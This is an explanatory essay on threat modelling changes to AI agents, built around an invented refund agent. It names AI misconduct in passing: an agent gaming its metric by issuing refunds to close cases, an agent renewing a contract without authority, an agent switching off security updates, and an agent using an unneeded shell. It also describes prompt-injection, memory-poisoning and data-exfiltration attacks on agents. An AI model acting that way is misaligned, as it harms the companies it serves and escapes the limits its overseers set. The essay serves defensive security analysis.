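# Threat modelling a proposed change to an AI agent: blast radius, escalation paths and side effects

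## What an AI agent is made of and what counts as a change

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with software around it that supplies instructions, memory and credentials. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop: the model plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The actions are discretionary because the model chooses the steps within the limits its developers set, whereas the developers of ordinary software decide in advance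 what it will do at each step.

Organisations usually change an agent after they first build it. They add a tool, widen a credential, rewrite the instructions, take the vendor's next model or stop checking the agent's work. Threat modelling such a change means asking beforehand what the worst plausible result is and what to do about it. Microsoft engineers were doing this for ordinary software around 1999, but it is less settled how far their methods apply to agents. In January 2026, as part of a wider inquiry, NIST asked the industry how patching an agent differs from patching other software. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents to the inquiry as a whole that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

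### The refund agent

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A company runs a customer support agent that handles 2,000 cases a day. The agent reads customer records and drafts replies, which staff send. The company proposes a release that would let the agent send replies itself and issue refunds of up to $200 each without approval. The release would also move the agent to a newer version of its model.

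This change alters several parts of the agent, though a project manager would count it as one. The agent gets a refund tool and a credential that the payment system will accept, and a member of staff no longer reads each reply. The model is different, and somebody will almost certainly have to rewrite the instructions, because the old ones didn't need to cover when a refund is due.

### The parts, and what it means to change them

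Published descriptions of agents divide them into different parts. Anthropic lists the model, harness, tools and environment, while OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists a model, tools and guardrails. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, describes eight layers. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, defines an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), for the model, tools, execution environment and privileges. The exact number of parts matters little, but Goel is right to list privileges separately, because two agents with the same model and tools pose very different risks if only one has an administrator's key. A finer division works better for reviewing changes, because people tend not to review parts they haven't listed.

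The model is the trained network that reads text and proposes the next step, such as a sentence to a customer or a call to a tool. Changing it usually means moving to a newer version. Anthropic notes that a single generation can change what agents are able to do, so after the switch the refund agent may solve cases it used to hand to staff, and may do so in ways its developers have never seen. The model can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because Liu's layers include fallback routing, where the software can send a request to a different model than usual.

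The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives with every case. It covers whom the model works for, what the refund policy is and what tone to take. The software adds other text to it, such as retrieved documents and files of written procedure. Liu points out that a team can change an agent's behaviour by editing one of these files, with no retraining. This is convenient, but it also means that someone in the support department with no security role can change how the agent spends money.

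The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. It runs the loop, passes on the model's tool calls, limits the number of rounds, shortens the history when it grows too long and resumes work after an interruption. Even a change that looks routine can do harm. For example, if a new setting makes the harness try again when the payment system is slow to answer, the customer gets the refund twice unless the refund tool recognises the repeated request. The harness also affects how well the agent works. Liu cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that varies the harness while holding the tasks and files constant, to show that changing only the harness can change the result of a task. In the experiments in *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, even routine settings such as timeouts and resource limits affected performance.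 Liu reasonably concludes that people should evaluate the model and the harness as a pair.

Tools are the functions that the model can call, such as searching old cases, sending an email or issuing a refund. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that approving access to a familiar service is not the same as approving every action the service exposes. A supplier's update may add a write action to a read-only connector, which changes the agent, possibly without its owner knowing.

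Credentials are the keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority. If the company gives the refund agent a payment key that can also edit customers' bank details, anything that can use the key directly can edit those details, and only the refund tool's limits prevent the agent from doing so. Goel uses the term "ambient authority" for privileges that an agent picks up from its surroundings this way, without anyone intending to grant them. Replacing a narrow key with a broad one counts as a change even if every tool keeps its name.

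Memory is whatever persists from one case to the next, such as histories, notes and saved procedures. The agent can change its own memory. If it saves a note that a certain customer always qualifies for a refund, it will behave differently in later cases, even though no engineer changed anything.

The execution environment is the machine and network where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. Anthropic compares an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network with the same agent on a personal phone. Moving the refund agent to a server that also holds payroll files would extend its reach without changing its code. OpenAI stresses that having a harness does not in itself protect against this; isolation has to come from the environment and the controls around it.

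The remaining parts are the safeguards, which are monitors and human approvals. Monitors are the software and people that watch what the agent does, keep records and raise alarms. Human approvals are the points at which a person must agree before the agent goes on. Changes to either are easy to overlook because they don't alter the agent's abilities, but they do affect how long a wrong action goes unnoticed, or whether anybody sees it before it takes effect. Approvals can also become less effective while the rules stay the same. Anthropic observes that when a task needs dozens of them, users "sometimes tune them out". As an example of a change to the rules, Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that from 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions in most plans of its coding agent. In that mode, a classifier screens the agent's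 actions, where previously the user had to click. Such a switch can replace the approver without changing the model or tools.

A change is any modification to an agent's model, harness, prompt, tools, credentials, memory, environment, safeguards or approval rules, whoever makes it. This definition is wider than common practice. OpenAI advises companies to review an agent again when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments, but doesn't list a new model version. The refund agent's release would still trigger a review because of the refunds, but a model swap three months later might not.

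### The terms of threat modelling

A threat model is a structured account of what a system does, what could go wrong, what people will do about it and how well they did it. Shostack (2024) reduces the work to four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* and asks people not to reword them.

Shostack's first question is "What are we working on?" For the company in the example, the answer is the release, which consists of two new powers and a new model. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team asked what it is building is tempted to reopen everything that already exists. The second question is "What can go wrong?" The agent might refund people to whom the company owes nothing, or send one customer's details to another. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" Besides fixing the problem, the company could cap the daily total, drop refunds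 from the release, insure against the loss or accept it. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the exercise found real problems and whether it was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, which Shostack wrote with fourteen others, uses the phrase "a good enough job" under *What is threat modeling?* He grants that this wording helps organisations that are just starting, but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

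Shostack's advice to focus on the part being changed doesn't fit AI agents very well. Replacing the model can change how the agent responds to every existing instruction, so a small release can affect parts of the agent that nobody is working on. But Shostack is also right to worry that the more of the system a team examines, the smaller the share of its findings it can act on.

Part of answering the opening question is finding the trust boundaries, as a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison explains. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. A customer's email crosses one when it enters the refund agent's context. An ordinary program can keep the email, as data, separate from its own code, but a model reads both its instructions and the email as the same kind of text. This makes prompt injection possible,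 in which the model follows text in a document, message or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a customer might complain about a late parcel and add a line in white type stating that a manager has already approved $200.

Least privilege is the principle that a component should have only the access its task requires. Goel gave an agent a general command shell for a task that required only reading and writing files, and the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. The test was small and used GPT-5.1, now an old model, so we can infer little from it about the rate today, but it illustrates that an agent may use a tool it doesn't need.

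An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model outputs. An example is a payment system that rejects any refund above $200. An instruction in the system prompt not to exceed $200 is only advice, even though it usually has the same result.

Blast radius is the harm that remains possible with enforced controls in place. OpenAI uses the term alongside measures of what an agent can reach and what it can finish on its own. In the example, each refund is limited to $200, but the number of refunds is unlimited. A $200 refund in each of the day's 2,000 cases would cost $400,000, and the total would be higher if the agent can pay twice on the same case.

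An escalation path is a chain of steps by which an agent, or someone steering it, gains more authority than it was meant to have. Goel describes a coding agent that runs in a locked-down container but can start the company's automated build system, which holds the credentials for live servers. The agent never sees those credentials, but it can write a script and have the build system run it.

A cascading failure is a fault in one component that causes faults in others. Suppose the refund agent wrongly records that the company charged a customer twice. A bookkeeping agent reads the record and changes the accounts to match. A third agent, looking for billing errors, then finds what looks like a pattern and starts writing to other customers.

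### Three sources of harm

An attacker may be steering the agent, for example through prompt injection. NIST also counts poisoned training data and backdoors planted in a model as means of attack. If one wording fails against the refund agent, an attacker can try another, and a few dozen attempts would hardly stand out among 2,000 cases a day. A low failure rate in testing is therefore less reassuring for attacks than for accidents.

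The agent can also make an honest mistake. Goel's working assumption is that agents are "benign but fallible". A post on Anthropic's engineering site gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The refund agent might confuse two customers with the same name. Nobody is searching for a weak spot here, so the frequency of errors matters most. An error in one case out of 200 means ten errors a day.

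The remaining source is a model that pursues its task by means nobody authorised. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but no one authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other cyber agencies, describes a starker case, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they need reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. A refund agent scored on closed cases could learn that refunding $50 closes nearly any case, and each refund would pass every permission check.

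Anthropic's engineers also distinguish an overeager model from one with a goal of its own, and add that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That is correct at the moment of action, but the cause still matters before a release, because a team that tests only with hostile emails will not find an agent that pays people to go away without being attacked.

### Four views of how to find the worst case

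People review changes to agents in four ways. Some go through catalogues of known attacks and failures and ask which ones the change makes possible. Some assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, so they limit what it can do. Some run the agent on the same tasks before and after the change and compare what it does. Others require every change to meet a fixed standard before release, however small the author thinks the change is.

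A careful company would probably combine several of these methods. Their advocates disagree on three questions, and the answers determine how far the company can rely on each method. The first is whether an agent's permissions show the worst it can do, or whether it can do more by combining them or getting around them. The second is whether a change affects only what the people making it intended, so that the company need only examine the refund tool. The third is whether a failure stays with the agent where it began or spreads to the other agents and systems that rely on that agent's work.

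## Listing the threats a change brings

The oldest of the four approaches is to write down, before release, how a change could go wrong. Its supporters mainly argue that flaws are easier to fix early. Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting once. A software team that finds a flaw late has fewer ways to fix it, because other software may already depend on the faulty part. He adds that a team is more likely to fix a problem in something it is already changing than in finished software, where the problem looks like a stray bug. The Threat Modeling Manifesto likewise calls for "early and frequent analysis". OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, says in its *Threat Modeling Project* that the purpose is to make informed decisions about risk, and that a typical result is a prioritised list of improvements.

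None of them claims outright that a change is unsafe to ship without such a list. The best argument for that claim is that tests guard only against failures somebody has thought of. The company will test whether the refund agent obeys hidden text only if someone has imagined a customer planting it. The argument is weaker for limits, because a cap on total daily refunds holds down losses even from causes nobody foresaw. But someone still had to notice that the total needed a cap as well as the single refund.

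### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

The best-known way to list threats is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) divides it into four steps. First, the team draws the system as a data-flow diagram and writes down its assumptions. Second, the team looks up which kinds of threat apply to each element of the diagram. Third, it works through a checklist of concrete threats for each pairing of element and threat type. Finally, it documents the threats that are real.

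A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (such as users), processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows of data between them. In the current diagram of the refund agent, emails flow from the customer to the agent, records flow from the customer database to the agent, and drafts flow from the agent to the staff, who send them on. The release adds four flows: refund requests from the agent to the payment system, confirmations back to the agent, money to the customer, and replies directly from the agent to the customer.

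Two parts of the release are easy to miss on this drawing. The release removes the flow of drafts to the staff, and a team that marks only additions will not mark the loss of this check. The drawing also doesn't show the new model, because the circle for the agent looks the same whichever model runs inside it.

STRIDE is named after six categories of threat. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all five of these and to the sixth, elevation of privilege. The table applies the categories to the refund request and the payment process that receives it.

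| Category | Meaning | Example on the refund request |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A person or program passes for another | A program that has copied the agent's key sends requests in its name |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or code without authority | Someone changes the amount or the receiving card on the way to the payment system |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | The payment log holds the agent's key but not the email behind the refund, so nobody can show who asked for it |
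| Information disclosure | Private information reaches someone with no right to it | The agent copies a customer's medical details into the "reason" field, where the payment supplier can read them |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users cannot use the system | A burst of small claims uses up the day's refund budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system normally protects | The payment key also permits changes to customers' bank details |

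A team could fill in the table in an hour, and every row gives the company something to fix, but the table omits the fraud the company probably fears most. If a customer lies about a parcel and the agent accepts the claim, the resulting request carries the right key, arrives unaltered and stays under $200. An experienced analyst might file this under elevation of privilege, reasoning that the customer's email has in effect acquired the agent's authority, but a beginner checking the diagram one element at a time would probably find nothing wrong with the flow.

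### Chains of permitted steps

Schneider (2026), a security consultant, raises this weakness as a general objection in *Threat modeling agentic AI*. He describes a STRIDE review of an office assistant that reads email. The mailbox requires a login, the software filters retrieved documents, only authorised staff can edit the system prompt, and every tool is on an approved list. Each component passes the review, yet an attack like EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking on anything, runs through components of this kind. The attacker's text enters with the data, changes the assistant's plan and triggers a permitted tool, and private information leaks out.

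Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reaches a similar view from 116 research papers. Chu argues that harm from agents often comes from a combination of authorised actions that are each harmless alone, and that lists sorted by type of attack don't show a designer where to put a defence. These lists also leave out timing, although a document that an agent reads today can plant something in its memory that takes effect weeks later. Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks building up across sessions. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general pattern.

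In Schneider's method, the analyst picks a place where outside text can enter and imagines a story in which a particular attacker puts something there. The analyst then follows the text through five zones: the inputs, the agent's planning, its tools, its memory and its messages to other agents. In each zone, the analyst asks what could go wrong, which control would prevent it and what happens if that control fails. The analyst then turns the most dangerous stories into attack trees.

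An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. The attacker needs all of the steps joined by "and", but only one of those joined by "or". Schneider finds that the goal is the hard part, because a vague one such as "compromise the agent" gives a vague tree. He borrows the sentence that product teams use for features: "As a certain person, I want something, so that I get some benefit." For the refund agent, the goal might be "As a customer whose parcel arrived, I want the agent to refund me, so that I keep both the goods and the money", which gives a short tree.

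- The customer gets a refund that the company does not owe. This needs all of the following:
  - The customer's email enters the agent's context.
  - The agent concludes that a refund is due, for any one of these reasons:
    - it obeys hidden text stating that a manager has approved $200;
    - it believes an invented story about a missing parcel;
    - it finds a note in its memory, planted by an earlier email, that this customer always qualifies.
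  - The payment system accepts the request because it checks the key and the amount but not the delivery record.
  - The money leaves before anyone looks.

The tree is useful mainly for choosing controls. A filter that strips hidden text closes one route to a wrong decision, but the customer can still lie. If the payment system checks the courier's delivery record, it blocks every route, because they all depend on the same later step. The control is worth having even if each fraud is small, because fifty accounts each claiming $200 a day would take $10,000 a day while making up only 2.5% of the cases.

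Schneider wants at least two independent controls on every important step, then tries to break them by asking "what if". Here the team might ask what happens when the courier's system is down. If the payment system approves refunds without checking during an outage, an attacker only has to wait for one.

Schneider acknowledges that STRIDE can handle chains if the analyst applies it to the whole path of an attack, and he presents his method as an addition to the older ones. He offers no trial comparing the two, and he sells assessments based on his own, so the claim that stories uncover more chains rests on his experience and on his examples, which fit agents well. The method is also limited to attacks that people think to describe in a story.

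### Lists written for agents

A catalogue of what has gone wrong, or could go wrong, with agents can prompt more threat stories. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, lists goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

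Much of this list overlaps with STRIDE. Abuse of identity, for instance, covers much of spoofing and elevation of privilege. But the list also names threats that STRIDE doesn't. A team using it would ask whether an email could redirect the refund agent's goal or leave something in its memory, and whether customers will believe a message that no employee has read. The team would also have to ask about rogue agents, the heading closest to an agent that hands out $50 refunds to close cases.

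MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Schneider uses it at the end to check that the analysis has skipped nothing. This suits the refund release, because a team that has to address the foundation model layer can't overlook the model swap, which doesn't appear on its diagram.

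These aids also have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three other AI-specific methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system has ten processes, seven data stores and 27 data flows, which makes it similar in size to a support agent. The methods found different threats from one another, and they gave little help with supply chains or with security problems that arise from how people behave. The weakness on human behaviour would matter for the refund release because it takes a person out of the process.

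Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue that threat modelling with MAESTRO or OWASP's material is too complex for developers with no security training. They start instead from what the agent can do, and their list of capabilities includes "business transactions" and "official communication", the two powers the refund agent is about to get. For each part, design choice or capability, the team asks how it might fail: through the agent's own error, outside manipulation or a faulty tool. The team then names the harm that would follow. A support manager could do this. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or a real case supports, as one way to keep the register sensible. But that would exclude failures nobody has seen yet, and a new model may well bring some.

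### Failures without an attacker

Security methods tend to assume an attacker, but two older techniques from safety engineering do not. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the American military of the late 1940s. The team lists every part, the ways each part can fail and the effect of each failure. In the common version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores.

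Suppose the refund tool pays twice when the payment system is slow to respond. The team might score this 3 for severity, 7 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 126. Sending one customer's details to another might score 9, 2 and 7, which also multiply to 126, though few companies would be equally concerned about the two failures. The scores help a team decide what to look at first, but a severe and rare failure needs a second look regardless of its total score.

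Different people can at least agree on such scores. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to agents that make payments and rates them under another scheme. Eight outside raters each scored a sample of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original rater's. Agreement was easier because most threats fell into the same few bands, and it doesn't show that the ratings were correct.

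FMEA examines the failure of one part at a time. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is based on the observation that serious accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The team first names the losses it wants to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. It then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, the team asks when the action would be unsafe. The controller might fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. It might also act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Finally, the team looks for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

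For the action "issue a refund", a wrong refund and a missing one are obvious threats. Asking about order is more productive, because the agent might pay before the warehouse has confirmed a return, or after a member of staff has already paid by hand. Looking for causes then leads to the feedback the agent receives. If the payment system confirms only that it received the request, not that it paid, the agent may reasonably try again. Examining feedback also reveals the problem with the agent that pays $50 to close cases. That agent controls refunds, but its only feedback is the number of cases closed. Neither FMEA nor a tree with a malicious customer at its root leads naturally to that problem, because nothing has broken and nobody has attacked.

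STPA therefore seems the better fit for agents, because their tools usually work and the uncertainty is in their decisions. But it is slow, and a team that changes a prompt every week will not redraw the control structure each time.

### Modelling only the difference

How much of the system to examine for each change depends partly on how long the examination takes. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that a team going through every element of its diagram separately would face 214 threats on average, and that a single analyst would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram. A company that releases something every fortnight cannot work that way, so if every change needs a written list of threats, the list has to be short.

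Irene Michlin, who helped write the Manifesto, proposed incremental threat modelling for this reason. The team takes the existing system as given, draws the new feature and whatever it touches, and asks which threats the change creates or makes worse. Old weaknesses that the change doesn't affect go on a separate list for later. Izar Tarandach, who also helped write the Manifesto, goes further with continuous threat modelling. He wants developers to "threat model every story" (a story is one small piece of planned work). They use a checklist in the form "if you did this, then check that", so they don't have to call in a security specialist whenever they touch a login page. The Manifesto supports both approaches with its principle that analysis should follow design changes in manageable portions.

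The usual reply is that old parts can become dangerous in new combinations. Schneider's final check is for what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a session that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The refund agent already reads customer records and emails from strangers, but so far staff have sent the replies. Once the agent sends them itself, an attacker can email it to ask for another customer's address, and it can send the address back. An incremental model that covers "the refund tool" would miss this threat, because it comes from combining the reply function, which looks like the harmless half of the release, with two abilities that nobody is changing.

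Aviv and colleagues constructed an example with an even smaller change. They studied the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for agents that shop on a user's behalf. In the example, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50. One part of the agent compares the payment authority it is about to request with what the user said, and raises an alarm if they differ. A release then changes only that part's prompt, so that it accepts differences that the circumstances appear to justify.

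A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no named payee. The altered checker accepts this range as reasonable. The user sees the higher ceiling but no warning and approves it, and the merchant charges $80. The researchers ran their demonstrations on a system they had built, since no complete public one existed, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how common it is.

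A diagram of that release would show no new flow, tool or permission. A reviewer who asked what could go wrong with the new wording might conclude, correctly, that the checker would sometimes be too lenient. It is more useful to ask who relies on the changed part behaving as it did before. Here the user did, because they took silence to mean that everything was in order.

That question seems to set a better boundary for an incremental model than the list of edited files. The team starts at the changed part and follows the flows outward until it reaches an enforced control. For a new button on a web page, the team soon reaches one, and Michlin's method keeps its advantage. For the refund tool, the team stops at the payment system's own limits. For a new model, the team could follow flows almost endlessly, and a company may do better to spend the time on tests.

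### How many threats people find

Even a team that draws the boundary in the right place may miss threats inside it. Scandariato and colleagues ran the first empirical study of how well STRIDE works, with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, ten teams analysed a publishing system for online newspapers. They had lectures on the method and about 50 pages of documentation, and the work counted towards their course grade.

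On average, a team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.81, but recall, the share of existing threats that a team found, was 0.36. The teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. The following year, four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls, and their recall was 0.31.

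Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, though it also reported 15 false ones, while another found eight and missed 52. Extra hours did not explain the difference. The students found the method fairly easy and seem not to have realised how much they had missed. For a company this is more worrying than the low recall, because a team that believes its list is complete has no reason to look further.

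The researchers in this study checked each team's report against the catalogue of threats that comes with STRIDE. They counted a threat as missed if it applied to the system and appeared in the catalogue but not in the report. They accepted a reported threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry. The study therefore measures how thoroughly people work through a checklist. It can't show whether the checklist covers the attacks that matter, because the researchers would have marked a new attack chain as incorrect if it matched no entry.

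The exercise still seems to have improved the students' thinking. Before using STRIDE, the four later teams wrote security requirements that assumed a login existed. Afterwards they asked for strong passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious logins. With four teams and no control group, the researchers rightly call this a preliminary observation, but it is some evidence that an incomplete list is better than none.

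Which threats a team finds may also matter more than how many. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who ranked threats at the end, and they discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. The other group finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats. However, the researchers found no difference in how productively or how soon the two groups discovered high-priority threats, so the result is suggestive at most. For the refund agent, it would favour working back from the money and the customer records.

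### How many threats AI models find

AI tools might be expected to help most with the threats that people overlook, because boredom doesn't affect how a model works through a checklist. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, using two applications deliberately built with a total of 70 security holes. They compared their own tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's older STRIDE tool, which uses fixed rules. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but no list of the holes.

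In its best set-up, which merged two runs on one of the applications, the AI tool covered 65 of the 70 holes, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The AI tool covered 53 when it had only the diagram of that application. Ten of the holes were in an AI customer support feature much like the refund agent. The AI tool at its best found all ten, and Microsoft's found none. The model may have seen these public applications in training, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce that risk.

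Aviv and colleagues found weaker results for an AI tool that used STRIDE. They ran STRIDE-GPT with GPT-5.3 on five versions of their payment system and compared its output with the 48 threats they had catalogued using MAESTRO. The tool fully matched 19 threats, partly matched 13 and missed 16. Two outside annotators agreed, after settling one dispute, that the 16 missed threats were valid and distinct.

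STRIDE-GPT did best on impersonation threats, missing one of nine. It missed four of ten threats in which someone manipulates what the agent understands, and four of seven that concern accountability after the event. Schneider's objection would predict the poor result on manipulation, but that result is tentative because the researchers wrote the catalogue themselves, ran the tool once per version and used another model for the first round of matching.

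In two studies, AI tools fell short of human experts at listing threats. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists by novices and experts, for two applications that used biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, particularly on the threats that experts raised. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (2025) tried three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

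These results probably differ from those of Adamov and colleagues because the studies counted different things. The vulnerabilities in a practice application tend to be textbook ones, which are covered in a model's training data, while the threats on an expert's list depend more on the particular system. All the models named in these tests are now old, so a current tool would probably miss fewer threats.

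False alarms remain the least studied part. Adamov and colleagues did not count them because, they argued, the number of valid threats has no upper limit. When Aviv and colleagues tested STRIDE-GPT, all 124 threats it generated matched an entry in the catalogue. That is encouraging, but several threats could match the same entry, so the figure doesn't show how many were repeats. *ThreatForest*, a 2026 system that writes attack trees, relies on a panel of models for its scores, and its developers did not measure how often it invents threats. Six of eight experts judged that an earlier tool, *Auspex* (2025), generated realistic threats.

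A support team with 124 threats to read before Friday's release needs to know how many it can safely skip, and none of these studies shows that. The team also needs threat descriptions it can use. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti propose in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a good description fits the system at hand, explains why the threat matters, and identifies the design flaw and a way to fix it. "A customer can hide an approval in white text, and the payment system will not check it" lacks only the fix, while "Prompt injection may occur" lacks all of these.

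Running a tool more than once can catch threats it missed the first time. On the larger of their two applications, Adamov and colleagues found 54 of 63 holes with one prompt, 52 with another, and 58 when they merged the results. But if each run adds something new, the team never knows that the list is complete. The company can therefore require an answer to every listed threat before it ships the refund agent, but it can't wait for a complete list.

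## Limiting what the agent can reach after the change

A list of threats is never complete, so some people assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong for a reason nobody predicted, and they focus on limiting the harm.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, recalls that about a decade ago companies stopped trying to keep out all malware. They assumed that some would get in, so they divided up their networks and cut back access. McKerchar wants companies to treat agents the same way, with controls outside the model that still work when an attacker is steering it.

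Some evidence supports his pessimism about keeping attackers out. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. The researchers could watch how a defence responded and try again. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers proposing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A group of 500 people competing for $20,000 beat all 12. Models have improved since that study in October 2025, but it is still a good reason to distrust a low failure rate from a fixed set of test attacks.

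*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, proves that no checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always stay within its permissions. Suppose such a checker existed. For any computer program, we could build an agent with instructions to simulate the program and to delete the root folder if and only if the program finishes. The checker would rate this agent unsafe exactly when the program finishes, so it would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that.

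The proof matters less in practice than it might seem, because it rules out only a checker that works for all conceivable agents. It does not rule out a checker for one particular agent, and a real harness can stop an agent after a set number of rounds. The company still can't check every case, because customers could write too many different emails.

A better argument for limiting what the agent can reach is that harmful effects are much easier to list than their causes. The refund agent might go wrong because of hidden text, a lying customer, a bug in the harness or a habit of paying people to close cases. But the release only adds the ability to pay money and send messages, and a limit on either works the same way whatever the cause.

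### OpenAI's three measures

OpenAI offers three measures for assessing an agent. The reachable surface is every record and system the agent can access, everything it can do there, and everywhere it can send information or money. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible under the enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another independent decision.

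The refund agent's maximum completed effect today is a bad draft waiting for a member of staff. After the release, the agent can issue refunds of up to $200 each, and nobody makes a decision between one refund and the next. The maximum then becomes the sum of all the refunds it can issue before somebody steps in.

OpenAI's example closely resembles the agent before its release. An agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person has to approve each reply before it goes out. But nothing limits what the agent can read. By the time anyone looks at the draft, the agent has already taken in the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

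Such routes can be hard to spot because the actions involved can seem harmless. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The email could include an image stored on an outside server, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image could send an attacker a download link for the user's files. A support agent whose drafts display images to staff could have the same vulnerability, even if staff approved every reply.

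OpenAI advises limiting what the agent reads and what it sends. A second model that flags doubtful payments can help, but an advisory check should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

### Computing what a change adds

A team can turn these measures into a short procedure.

1. List the agent, its credentials, its tools, the data it could read or alter, and the destinations where information or money could end up.
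2. Draw an arrow wherever one of these gives access to another. Mark the arrows that an enforced control blocks until someone else agrees.
3. Start at the agent and follow every arrow, then every arrow from there, until nothing new turns up. This gives the reachable surface.
4. Repeat the search without the marked arrows. This gives what the agent can finish alone.
5. Redraw the graph with the change in place and run both searches again.
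6. Examine everything that appears in a search after the change but not in the same search before it.
7. For each new effect, estimate the damage as the smaller of two figures: (rate × loss per action × time until stopped), and any enforced cap.
8. Put effects that nobody can reverse, such as disclosure, on a separate list.

Step 4 matters for the refund agent because its replies could already reach customers through the staff. Comparing only the surfaces it can reach before and after the change would therefore show no difference in sending. The second search shows that the agent can now send replies without anyone's approval.

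Drawing the graph is most of the work, since searching it is trivial for a computer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, recommends drawing two graphs. One shows authority, meaning who may do what on whose behalf, and the other shows where information comes from and where it can go. A tool belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to use it and reads what it returns. If the company drew only the authority graph, customers' emails would barely appear, since customers have no authority over the payment system. The information graph shows a path from a stranger's email, through the model, to the amount of a refund.

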